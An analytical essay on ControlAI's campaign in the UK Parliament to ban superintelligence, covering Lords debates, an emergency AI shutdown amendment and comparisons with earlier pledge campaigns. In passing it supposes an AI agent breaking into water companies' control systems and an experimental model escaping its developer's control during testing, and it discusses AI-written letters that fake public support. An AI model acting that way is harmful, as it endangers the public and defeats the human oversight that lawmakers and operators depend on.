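Language models can now add the personal touches that once showed a constituent's effort. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails on a range of political issues to 7,132 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the rest. In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), they reported that legislators replied to the AI's emails only two percentage points less often than to those written by people.

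The experiment measured replies, not whether either kind of letter changed a legislator's mind. It shows that offices had trouble telling the two kinds apart, or didn't try. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models available in 2026, so any remaining difference in quality has probably disappeared.

Campaigns can fake public support without AI. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. AI makes it easier to word each fake letter differently, so an office can no longer catch them by looking for duplicates. Honest campaigns will also suffer if staff begin to assume that any well-written letter from a stranger was written by AI.

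Tools that tailor letters for real constituents complicate the problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* drafts a message around the issues a user selects, lets the user edit it and sends it to the relevant representatives. Such a letter can be sincere, but its tailoring no longer shows that the sender put much work into it. ControlAI uses a fixed text, which is not presented as personal. If polished letters no longer show effort, calls and visits should gain influence, as should any way of confirming that the writer is a real constituent.

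Legislators' offices can also use AI to write replies. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch reported in 2023 that constituents may respond well to AI-drafted replies that a human has checked, although poor ones can damage trust. An office that uses AI this way could answer more people without the MP learning more about what they think.

### Whipped MPs and unelected peers

The American experiments probably overstate how much the same messages would influence MPs. New Hampshire's representatives have no personal staff, so a constituent's email usually reaches them directly. An MP's staff normally see constituents' emails first and may answer them without the MP reading them.

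Party discipline is a larger difference. Whips tell MPs how to vote on most government business, and MPs rarely disobey. American state parties have fewer ways to punish a member who disobeys. An MP persuaded by 100 emails about superintelligence may therefore still vote with the government, because losing the whip is more likely to end their career than disappointing 100 voters.

Whips care much less about many other things constituents ask for. An MP can sign the campaign statement or write to a minister without rebelling, and MPs often have more freedom on private members' bills. So emails may well help ControlAI collect signatures, but we can't infer from the American results that the MPs who sign would vote against the government.

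Letters can also influence the government through its own MPs. Best for Britain's *Hey-MP.uk FAQs*, for another postcode tool, argue that it is worth writing even to an unhelpful MP because MPs talk to each other. In 2011 the government dropped a plan to sell public forests after more than half a million people signed a petition and many wrote to their MPs. Ministers could see that their own backbenchers were uncomfortable. But people already cared about forests, and most have never thought about superintelligence. Brexit was also a famous issue when researchers ran an email experiment with People's Vote, which campaigned for a second referendum. Their LSE blog post says they studied how well mass emails mobilised supporters to put pressure on politicians, which has to happen before MPs can respond.

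The American findings may apply best to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, because their members represent fewer people than MPs do. Those members, however, cannot vote on a ban at Westminster.

Peers have no constituents. Anyone may write to one, and ControlAI advises organisations to email them directly, but writers can't threaten to vote for someone else, so they have to rely on their argument or some other connection with the peer. Of the 120 supporters on ControlAI's May list, 44 were peers, so constituent pressure can't directly explain their signatures, which make up more than a third of the total.

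## From signatures to debates and a shutdown amendment, January to August 2026

In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence within three weeks. In March, Alex Sobel tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency, and by late August Lord Clement-Jones had tabled a version of it in the Lords. ControlAI worked with Sobel on the amendment and briefed some of the peers who spoke in January. Parliamentarians who had only signed a statement now had to say what they wanted the government to do, and a minister had to answer them.

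### Lord Fairfax's debate, 8 January

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The head of MI5, Ken McCallum, had recently warned of autonomous systems that might evade human control. Fairfax used a question for short debate, which gives peers about an hour and a minister's reply but no vote.

Twelve peers spoke besides the minister, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. At least three of them, Lord Goldsmith, Viscount Camrose and Lord Clement-Jones, have signed ControlAI's campaign statement. Fairfax went far beyond that statement, urging the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in the UK, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thanked ControlAI for its help with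 his speech and made the same mistake it had, treating Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe as the chance of AI destroying humanity.

Goldsmith joined Fairfax in asking for a prohibition that day, but none of the other ten speakers did. Goldsmith said that many of the people in the room had already called for one. ControlAI's statement asks only for binding regulation, so he may have been thinking of other open letters, such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Clement-Jones had signed.

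Goldsmith also asked whether very large data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. The most advanced AI depends on scarce chips that companies install in these data centres. Sobel's amendment, two months later, contained much the same idea.

Several of the others wanted the regulation Labour had promised, and some had different worries. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, thought long before any system escaped human control, Britain might come to depend on American suppliers it could neither inspect nor leave. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and talked mostly about power cuts and severed undersea cables. Camrose wanted governments to agree on what "artificial general intelligence" means before regulating it, and thought national rules alone would not work.

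Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted that advanced AI had become a matter of national security and that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030. He said existing regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use". Equality law, for instance, already applies to an employer who uses AI to choose between job applicants. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this approach let the developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation. Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally thought a single AI bill would struggle to cover everything. He did not mention extinction or respond to the request for a ban.

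### Lord Hunt's case for a moratorium

Ministers kept to this position at oral questions on 26 January and again pointed to regulators in particular fields, such as the one for medicines. There, Baroness Harding, a Conservative, pressed for something like the committee on embryo research that Mary Warnock chaired in the early 1980s. Several peers took up her idea three days later, in a debate also republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour signatory of the campaign statement, had asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence.

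Hunt first tried to show that the danger was a matter for government by quoting an AISI report from December 2025, which said that in the worst case AI's unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He then argued that companies would not stop by themselves, since each felt it had to speed up because its competitors were, and that governments therefore had to act together. He thought they had a reason to, because armed forces were building AI into their weapons and infrastructure, and neither the US nor China would benefit from losing control of them.

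Hunt told peers who thought a treaty impossible that countries had reached agreements in times at least as tense. He cited a nuclear treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. These precedents are mixed. The nuclear treaty may have been the 1987 one on intermediate-range missiles, which the US left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Both agreements covered existing weapons that inspectors could count, whereas inspectors enforcing a moratorium on superintelligence would have to recognise research that led towards something nobody had built.

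The Warnock committee is a better precedent for acting early. It proposed barring scientists from keeping human embryos alive for more than 14 days, when they could do so for only about two. Hunt argued that Britain could again settle a moral question before the technology arrived, and that clear rules had helped British embryology to flourish. But the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists when Parliament adopted it, whereas AI companies have spent billions of dollars approaching the point at which Hunt wanted them to stop.

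Hunt also mentioned that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said, a week earlier, that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. That commits Hassabis to very little, because everyone else has to agree first, but it supports Hunt's claim that companies in a race need governments to stop it.

The ten peers who spoke besides the minister divided evenly. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international rules "our only hope". The Bishop of Hereford thought it the only safe course until developers could give machines something like wisdom and a reliable way to shut them down. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, asked the government to recognise extinction risk as a national security priority and to lead efforts towards a prohibition. Clement-Jones described the Red Lines call to prohibit superintelligence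 until scientists broadly agreed on how to build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. He weakened his case by saying that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years, when it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it.

Most of the doubters accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but thought it impossible while Donald Trump was president, and wanted British companies to report what they were developing. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought nobody could enforce a moratorium. He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on whether to legally require companies to let AISI test their models. Lord Patel also expected moratoriums to fail, and worried about losing medical research. Lord Stevenson, from Hunt's party, hoped the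 minister would confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, was the most worried about rivals. He argued that North Korea had acquired a nuclear weapon even though building one takes enormous, visible facilities. Superintelligence would be easier to hide, he said, so a country that stopped alone would leave its development to North Korea or al-Qaeda. This is a good argument against a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. It is also doubtful, for now, that superintelligence would be easier to hide, since the most advanced systems need scarce chips and huge data centres, as Goldsmith pointed out. Markham's claim would be more convincing if researchers found ways to train such systems with much less computing power.

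Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, described AISI's testing of more than 30 models, £15 million for research on keeping AI under control, and Britain's part in international bodies. She said the government was prepared to take further action but would not speculate about legislation. She did not answer Hunt's question about whether it would propose a moratorium. She closed by arguing that Britain's safety depended on being competitive in AI, which implies that a halt would also carry a risk.

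### The shutdown amendment

On 18 March 2026, Sobel tabled his amendment, NC12, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that was very likely to become law. The bill updates 2018 rules that require providers of essential services to protect their computer systems. The government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that a water company's systems might include pump controls, water-quality monitors and customer billing. The bill also extends the rules to data centres, so Sobel could use it to propose a power to shut them down.

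The amendment would apply only in what it calls an "AI security or operational emergency". The technology secretary (or another secretary of state) would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the rules cover.
- An AI system caused or contributed to this, whether it acted by itself or on someone's instructions.
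- The result is a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

Ministers could then order the shutdown of the AI system or the whole data centre. Within seven days they would have to give Parliament a report with their reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House. The operator could ask the High Court to change or cancel the requirements, or to order compensation.

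Much of the text concerns preparation. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not restart until they had reported what happened and acted to prevent it from happening again. The minister would also have to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'".

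Under the amendment's opening line, regulations "may" confer these powers, so passing it would not have created a kill switch. Ministers would still have had to write the regulations, and a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to. The six-monthly report was compulsory, so it might have been the only part that took effect.

By 3 June, 11 MPs had added their names, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Seven were Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and the Labour rebels John McDonnell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan. Computer Weekly and other outlets covered the proposal. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligence beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike" in the harm it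 caused, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

The amendment's list of sponsors, however, is much shorter than ControlAI's list of signatories. At least 32 of the 44 MPs on ControlAI's list in May did not sponsor the amendment. Some may not have known about it, but sponsoring an amendment to a government bill is also much more likely to bring an MP into conflict with the whips than signing the campaign statement.

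### One emergency, worked through

Suppose Parliament had passed the amendment, and ministers had made the regulations. Thousands of British firms use an AI agent that runs in a data centre west of London. One night the agent starts breaking into the control systems of several water companies, and pumps fail across two counties.

The minister would probably have the power to act. The water companies' systems are compromised, the agent appears to be the cause, and so many people losing water is a large-scale disruption of an essential service. The minister would not have to prove who or what had started the agent. She could call the operator on the secure line and order it to switch off the agent. If the operator couldn't isolate the agent, she could order the whole building shut down, though this might also cut off hospitals and banks whose data was held there. If she reasonably believed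 that the operator was breaking its legal duties, the regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off the machines themselves.

If the agent ran in Virginia, the amendment would not let a British minister give orders to the American data centre. She could ask the US government for help and tell the water companies to disconnect whatever they could. But banning the agent's use in Britain would not necessarily stop the attack, because the agent can attack companies from outside even if they don't use it.

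A British kill switch would cover only machines in Britain, and the US government has more power in this area than the British government does. A few days before MPs debated the amendment, the Trump administration used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The episode shows why British politicians in both Houses were already uneasy about depending on foreign AI.

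The amendment also would not have covered an AI system that its developer had not yet released, because its definitions included only systems available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An experimental model that escaped during testing would not have counted, even if it ran in a British data centre and did the same damage. People who fear superintelligence worry about this situation because a company might lose control of its most capable system before the public had heard of it.

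### The Commons, 16 June

Sobel had already raised AI on 2 June, in a debate about national emergencies. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records him naming AI and data centres as one of two kinds of emergency that demanded agility and long-term planning, the other being climate and nature. Two weeks later he argued for the amendment at report stage, when any MP can propose changes to a bill.

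His speech, in Hansard (2026), was mostly about cyber-attacks. He described a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, an NHS supplier, which disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. He also mentioned Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had not released it publicly. He said the cost of compliance would be minimal because some data centres already had the necessary equipment. He mentioned superintelligence only near the end, as something companies were racing towards.

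The Synnovis attack shows how much damage a failure of NHS computer systems can do, but human criminals carried it out, so it would not have met the amendment's test. Sobel's legal precedent was the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make sweeping emergency regulations, including to take over or destroy property. If that Act already allows them to close a data centre in a catastrophe, the amendment mainly added preparation. That is still valuable, because a minister with the legal power to order a shutdown may have no quick way to carry it out.

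Melanie Ward, the Labour MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy, spoke more directly about superintelligence. She warned that systems more capable than any human could begin to act outside our control, with "extremely dangerous consequences for humanity". She compared AI to social media, which Parliament was then struggling to regulate a decade too late. Luke Myer, whose local council had lost more than £10 million in a cyber-attack, also supported last-resort powers over data centres. Neither he nor Ward was among the sponsors on 3 June.

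The minister said he recognised their concerns but thought the bill already dealt with them. The bill let the government give directions to an organisation covered by the rules if a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, endangered national security. Such a direction could require the organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model".

This was a reasonable reply, and the minister's power was in one respect wider than Sobel's, because he could use it before anything had gone wrong and without a catastrophic risk. But the power seems better suited to directing the victims of an attack than its source. In the imagined emergency, the minister could tell the water companies to disconnect, but he might have no grounds to order the data centre's operator to do anything, because the data centre's systems would be working normally. He also said nothing about secure lines, equipment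 or exercises, which the amendment would have made compulsory.

Sobel had already said that he would not force a vote. He asked for a meeting instead, and the minister encouraged him and Ward to work with the government. MPs voted on three other proposals that day, and Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the results:

| Proposal | For | Against |
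|---|---|---|
| A strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology | 77 | 255 |
| A register of hostile foreign powers | 151 | 258 |
| No sharing of information with countries that lack fair trials | 162 | 246 |

In the closest vote, a proposal backed by the Conservative front bench lost by 84. The shutdown amendment had only 12 names, so it would almost certainly have lost by more. Withdrawing it quietly kept the minister friendly and avoided a bad defeat, but it also means nobody knows how many of the campaign's signatories would have voted for the amendment. The bill then passed its third reading without a vote and went to the Lords.

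### The Lords version

Clement-Jones tabled his version with Kidron and Harding, who had both spoken in Fairfax's debate. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called it a "vital safety net", which ministers would use only as a last resort. Most of the text is Sobel's, but Clement-Jones's changes, shown in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), fill some of the gaps.

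The new version puts duties on companies that provide AI to many people in Britain, as well as on the owners of data centres. Read broadly, this could include an American company with British customers, though a minister would find it hard to enforce an order against a company with no staff or property in Britain. An emergency could also now start with any AI system operating from a data centre, including an unreleased one. Sobel's text made it an offence to neglect the required preparations but set no penalty, and the new version allows up to two years in prison.

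The redrafting also introduced mistakes. A minister who uses the enforcement powers has to give the operator written notice and tell it about its right to go to court, but the draft mistakenly attaches this duty to the subsection that sets the prison sentences. Peers would have to correct mistakes like this before the clause could become law.

Clement-Jones also tabled an amendment to give AISI legal powers over some of the most advanced AI systems. AISI could set safety standards, inspect the systems and their developers, and make a company suspend a system that did not meet the standards. It could use these powers when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to essential services, without waiting for a disaster. The amendment is closer than a kill switch to the binding regulation that signatories of ControlAI's statement had asked for.

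The government had meanwhile tabled new powers of its own. Under Baroness Lloyd's amendments, ministers could order an organisation that provides essential services to stop using, disable or remove a supplier's product if the product could endanger national security, wherever in the world the supplier was. The government could also tell the organisation to keep the order secret, whereas Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted a public report within a week.

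| | Sobel's amendment | Clement-Jones's version | Government's supplier powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers | Organisations that use the product |
| What ministers can order | Shutdown of a data centre or the AI it runs | Shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system | An end to using the product, or its removal |
| When they can act | After a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | After a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | When the product poses or could pose a risk to national security |
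| Unreleased AI | Does not count | Can count as the cause | Counts only if the organisation uses it or might use it |
| AI running abroad | Out of reach | Perhaps within reach, but hard to enforce | British users have to stop using it |

On 26 August, peers were still adding amendments ahead of the bill's Grand Committee stage, where the Lords examines some bills in detail. Peers don't vote in Grand Committee, so a single objection is enough to stop an amendment there. If the government kept refusing, Clement-Jones would have to wait for the Lords report stage to force a vote. Even if he won, the Commons could overturn the result.

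### How far the government moved

The supplier powers are the one clear change in the government's position during these months. In June the minister said the bill's existing powers were enough, but by late August his colleague in the Lords was asking for more. ControlAI and Sobel may have helped bring this about, since the new powers would let ministers cut British organisations off from a dangerous AI model hosted abroad. But the text does not single out AI, and the powers fit at least as well with a complaint several MPs made in June about Chinese-made parts that connect buses, power grids and much else to the internet.

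Ministers barely changed their position on the companies that develop AI. Leong in January and the minister in June both called AI a security problem, and both thought it was mainly up to the organisations that use AI to address it. Clement-Jones had argued in the Lords on 29 January that this could not work for superintelligence, because regulators cannot control how people use a system that is more intelligent than the regulators. He said they have to act while a company is still developing it. Neither Leong nor Lloyd answered that argument or told peers when to expect the promised bill.

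The campaign got its subject onto the official record, with speakers from several parties and some serious opponents. A year earlier, ControlAI's staff had been explaining superintelligence to people who knew AI mostly through chatbots. Now peers were arguing about whether a treaty could be enforced, which is a far more useful disagreement. But by the end of August neither House had voted on a shutdown power, and no signatory had yet been forced to choose between the campaign and the party whips.

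## How pledge campaigns on other issues turned out

Many campaigns before ControlAI's persuaded legislators to sign pledges, and some signatories later had to choose between keeping their promise and obeying the party whips. A few of these campaigns helped bring about major laws. Others got more MPs to sign than ControlAI has, but no law followed.

### Eight British campaigns

In 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's work in the UK with eight other campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, and they declared a conflict of interest because of its ties to ControlAI. They also argue that giving ControlAI more money would be an excellent investment, which is another reason to check how they reached their conclusion.

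The eight campaigns were chosen for variety in method, size and political context. The largest included Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change. The smallest was the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, a faction of Conservative MPs that had no staff. Only about half of the eight asked parliamentarians to support a particular policy. Greenpeace collected promises from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign did so from local councillors. Results UK, a development charity, counted the members of parliamentary groups that it helps to run.

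All eight campaigns were well known and fairly successful. That makes them a high standard for comparing speed, but they can't show how often such campaigns fail, because the sample excludes those that failed unnoticed.

The authors also rated how much each campaign asked of its supporters and how new its subject was. These ratings are mostly their own judgement, and some are debatable. For example, they thought that the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the EU, asked less of MPs than ControlAI did. Yet Conservative MPs who supported a referendum in 2011 were opposing their own prime minister, and signing ControlAI's statement is less risky than that for Labour MPs.

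### Was ControlAI unusually fast?

The claim that ControlAI recruited quickly relies on a comparison with Zero Hour, a small group that campaigns for a Climate and Nature Bill. The authors consider Zero Hour's campaign the most similar to ControlAI's. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year, while Zero Hour gained 246 in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI therefore appears to have recruited about twice as fast.

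However, ControlAI's total includes 32 devolved legislators, while Zero Hour's includes only MPs (192) and peers (54). The table below assumes that ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were 46 MPs and 47 peers.

| New supporters per year | ControlAI | Zero Hour | People's Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPs | about 35 | about 35 | 87 |
| Peers | about 35 | about 10 | not counted |
| Members of devolved legislatures | 24 | not counted | not counted |
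| Total | 94 | 45 | 87 |

ControlAI's whole lead over Zero Hour comes from peers and devolved legislators. The peers have helped by obtaining both debates on superintelligence in January 2026. But a ban would have to pass the Commons, and ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour did and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge.

The Big Ask gained support faster than any of them. The authors list 412 MPs over a campaign of three and a half years, or 118 a year. But those MPs signed an early day motion, which lapses at the end of the parliamentary session, and that session ended about 18 months after the launch. The true rate was therefore at least 275 a year, although signing a motion commits an MP to very little.

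An average over 16 months also favours a young campaign, because the people who are easiest to persuade tend to sign first. ControlAI's published total hardly changed between May and August 2026, so extending the count to late August would bring its rate below 80 a year. Comparing the first 16 months of every campaign would be fairer, but the paper doesn't give Zero Hour's figures for that period.

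ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed a Climate Change Act, adopted a target of net zero emissions and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge started when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI had to explain what superintelligence was before it could ask for anything, so it did well to match Zero Hour's pace among MPs. But a new subject also had an advantage, because no party had a position on superintelligence to defend, whereas Zero Hour was asking MPs to demand more from governments that thought they had already acted.

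The claim that ControlAI was more efficient is weaker. The authors estimate that ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each of its roughly three parliamentary staff. They estimate that Zero Hour had one or two such staff, which means it gained between 22 and 45 per staff member and may have been more efficient than ControlAI. If we count only MPs, ControlAI gained about 12 a year per staff member, Zero Hour 17 to 35, and the People's Pledge 17 to 29.

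These figures leave out much unpaid work, especially at Zero Hour, which had 75,523 registered supporters putting pressure on their MPs. Given its small staff, ControlAI has probably been unusually good at recruiting peers, but the evidence doesn't show that it has recruited MPs unusually fast.

### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask campaign in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. The motion it asked MPs to sign described climate change as a threat to civilisation and expressed hope for a bill to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3% every year, with regular reports on progress. In all, 412 MPs signed, or 64% of the Commons. They had not promised to vote for anything, and Friends of the Earth could not punish them if they lost interest.

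It could, however, show MPs how many constituents cared. Its 200,000 letter-writers averaged about 310 per constituency, roughly 20 times the number of emails per MP that ControlAI's British supporters had sent by May 2026. More than 100 organisations joined the coalition behind it.

Party politics then helped the campaign. David Cameron, who had become Conservative leader in December 2005, wanted his party to look greener. In September 2006 he publicly joined Friends of the Earth in asking for a climate bill, so Labour ministers risked appearing less committed than the opposition. Two months later the government announced a bill in the Queen's Speech.

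From then on, ministers controlled the drafting, the timetable and the whips. The Commons gave the bill its third reading in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3, and it became law the next month as the Climate Change Act. The Act required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 and replaced the annual targets in the motion with limits for five-year periods.

No Labour signatory had to rebel to get this result. If the signatures mattered, they did so before the government decided, by showing ministers that a bill would be popular and easy to pass. We can't separate the effect of the signatures from that of Cameron or the Stern Review, a government report on the economics of climate change that came out just before the Queen's Speech.

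The vote for the Act was nearly unanimous, but in October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, by then the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it.

### The People's Pledge and Zero Hour

The People's Pledge, which began in March 2011, asked voters to promise to use their votes to help secure a referendum on EU membership, and it listed the MPs who supported one. Its organisers knew Westminster well. John Mills, a Labour donor, chaired it, and its director had sat on Labour's national executive.

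Its supporters were tested in October 2011, when the Commons voted on a backbench motion for a referendum. According to lgonza and a co-author, 81 Conservative MPs defied the whip to support it. The motion lost by 483 votes to 111 and would not have bound the government, but Cameron, by then prime minister, could see how many of his own MPs were willing to embarrass him.

In April 2012 the campaign also held an unofficial ballot in Thurrock, a marginal constituency, and about 90% of those who took part wanted a referendum. Cameron promised one in January 2013, and Parliament legislated for it after the Conservatives won the 2015 election.

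The People's Pledge deserves only a small part of the credit. Conservative MPs had argued about Europe for decades, and the UK Independence Party was taking votes from them. As with the climate bill, party leaders changed their policy when refusing began to look likely to lose them votes.

Zero Hour has not created that kind of pressure, despite having the support of about four times as many MPs as ControlAI. Its bill got about as good an opportunity as a private member's bill can get in January 2025, when Roz Savage, a Liberal Democrat MP who had won a high place in the lottery for such bills, brought it to second reading. The government opposed it, and Savage agreed not to force a vote on the bill in return for further talks with ministers. The House then voted 120 to 7 to adjourn the debate, and the bill did not become law.

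The declared support of 192 MPs, nearly 30% of the Commons, was not enough to overcome the government's opposition. The adjournment doesn't show that Zero Hour's supporters were insincere, because the sponsor had agreed to the compromise.

### The tuition-fee pledge

Before the May 2010 general election, the National Union of Students asked candidates to promise to "vote against any increase in fees in the next parliament" and to press for a fairer system. All 57 Liberal Democrats who won seats had signed the pledge, as had many candidates from other parties. The Liberal Democrats also promised in their manifesto to phase out tuition fees.

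The pledge's wording left almost no room for interpretation, because anyone could check it against an MP's voting record. The union had also photographed candidates, including the party's leader, Nick Clegg, holding their signed pledges.

The Liberal Democrats then formed a coalition with the Conservatives. The coalition agreement allowed their MPs to abstain on fees, but abstaining would still have broken their promise to vote against an increase. In December 2010 the government proposed raising the maximum fee in England from about £3,300 a year to £9,000. Of the 57 Liberal Democrat MPs, 28 voted for the increase, 21 voted against it, and 8 abstained or were away. It passed by 323 votes to 302, and would have failed if 11 of the 28 had kept their promise to vote against it.

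Many of the 28 were ministers, who would have had to resign to vote against the government. Two of the party's MPs resigned as ministerial aides to vote against it. The others apparently thought staying in government was worth the damage, or underestimated it.

Clegg apologised in 2012 for making a promise the party could not be sure of keeping. In 2015 the party fell from 57 seats to 8. Fees were not the only cause, because many left-leaning voters would have abandoned the Liberal Democrats anyway for going into coalition with the Conservatives. Voters also didn't clearly distinguish between MPs who had kept the promise and those who had broken it. Of the eight MPs who survived, four had voted for the fee increase and four against.

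The students' union obtained an unusually precise promise from MPs who turned out to hold the deciding votes, but fees still nearly tripled. The precise wording made the breach obvious and probably more politically damaging, but it did not give the MPs a reason to keep the promise that outweighed their reasons for staying in the coalition.

### The American tax pledge

Grover Norquist's group, Americans for Tax Reform, has had much more success with its Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which dates from the mid-1980s. *The "No New Taxes" Pledge* (Gale and Kelly, 2004) describes the pledge's two promises. Signatories promise to "oppose any and all efforts to increase the marginal income tax rates" on people and businesses, and to oppose any net cut in tax deductions and credits unless lower rates fully offset it.

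As of June 2004, 216 members of the House of Representatives and 42 senators had signed the Americans for Tax Reform pledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Take the no-pledge pledge* (2011) put the House total at 236. By July 2026, the totals were 194 House members and 44 senators, according to Americans for Tax Reform's *About the Pledge*. The group says that 88% of the Republicans now in Congress have signed and none of the Democrats have.

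The group treats the promise as binding for as long as the signatory holds the office. It publicises breaches and attacks politicians who support tax increases. It also decides what counts as a breach. According to MPR News' *Anti-tax pledge directs budget debates nationwide* (2011), Norquist declared that year that Californian legislators would be breaking the pledge if they let the public vote on a tax increase.

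Michael Tomz of Stanford and Robert Van Houweling of Berkeley have tried to explain why such a promise might hold. An interest group cannot know in advance whether a politician will keep a promise. It can try to pick true believers, or reward and punish politicians over many years. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that a public pledge gives the group another option, because even voters who disagree with the pledge will punish a politician who breaks it. The American Prospect's *Anti-Tax Pledge Electoral Consequences* (2012) reproduces their summary.

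In 2011, when Congress was deadlocked over the national debt, Tomz and Van Houweling ran survey experiments to test how voters react when a politician breaks a pledge not to raise taxes. Respondents chose between unnamed senators, one of whom had signed the pledge and then supported higher taxes. According to WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012), even people who wanted taxes to rise thought this senator was dishonest and spineless. Tomz and Van Houweling calculated that a Republican who broke the pledge would lose support against a Democrat who had never signed it, unless 98% of voters wanted higher taxes.

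The 98% figure probably exaggerates the danger to real politicians of breaking a pledge. The journalist Ezra Klein pointed out that respondents knew little about the imaginary senators apart from the pledge. Voters know much more about a real senator, and a popular one might survive. Respondents also couldn't miss the broken promise, whereas many real voters would never hear of it.

Signatories have found ways around the pledge. Hsieh describes in *Why Top Republicans Are Bailing on the Norquist Pledge* how several leading Republicans said in late 2012 that they would abandon it to avoid the "fiscal cliff", a set of automatic tax rises and spending cuts. Congress then let tax rates rise for the richest Americans. Norquist ruled that nobody had broken the pledge, because the old rates had expired a few hours before the vote, so the bill counted as a tax cut.

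State politicians have sometimes been less careful to keep their pledges. Conduit News (2019), a conservative outlet that opposed the taxes, found that 21 of 23 signatories in the Arkansas legislature had voted for at least two of the tax increases it tracked.

Gale and Kelly found that members of Congress who signed the pledge kept to its wording but did less to serve its purpose, which was to limit the size of government. Nearly all of them voted for the tax cuts of 2001, 2002 and 2003, but 86% also voted for a new Medicare prescription benefit, the largest expansion of such spending in decades. The pledge did not mention spending, or most taxes other than income tax.

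It's hard to know how much of this behaviour the pledge caused. Republicans who sign it mostly dislike taxes already, and their leaders usually want the same thing. The pledge also has an advantage over ControlAI's campaign because its signatories only have to stop a change. When Congress does nothing, tax rates usually stay where they are. Superintelligence is legal to develop unless Parliament acts, so ControlAI needs a majority to pass a law.

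### A Czech test of pledge-keeping

In 2013 a Czech coalition called Reconstruction of the State asked parliamentary candidates to promise "to support and vote for" nine anti-corruption laws listed in the pledge. The government had just collapsed after a corruption scandal, and volunteers took the pledge to candidates during the early election that followed. Of the 200 deputies elected, 165 had signed, and every vote on the laws was recorded.

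Frank Bold's *How Citizens Pushed Through 5 Anti-Corruption Laws* (2017), an account by one of the groups involved, reports that parliament at first passed only one of the nine laws. The coalition reminded deputies of their promise before important votes and published each deputy's record online in simple charts. By 2017 five of the laws had passed. That is a good result, but the 165 deputies who signed made up more than four-fifths of the chamber, and all nine laws would have passed easily if they had all kept their word.

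The economist Ivana Tománková used the records to find out whether voters punished the deputies who broke their pledge. Czech voters choose a party and can also mark a few candidates on its list, so a deputy can lose personal support even when the party does well. Her paper, *Electoral Consequences of Individual Politicians' Pledge Fulfilment* (2023), covers 124 deputies who stood again in 2017, 95 of whom had signed the pledge. The signatories had broken it four times on average.

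Each breach lowered a deputy's share of these personal votes by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The average share was about 7%, so four breaches would have lowered it by less than one point. The result was also close to what chance could produce. Voters did seem to care about the broken promise itself, because they did not punish deputies who opposed the bills without having signed. This supports Tomz and Van Houweling's theory about why pledges matter, but the penalty was far smaller than their experiments would suggest.

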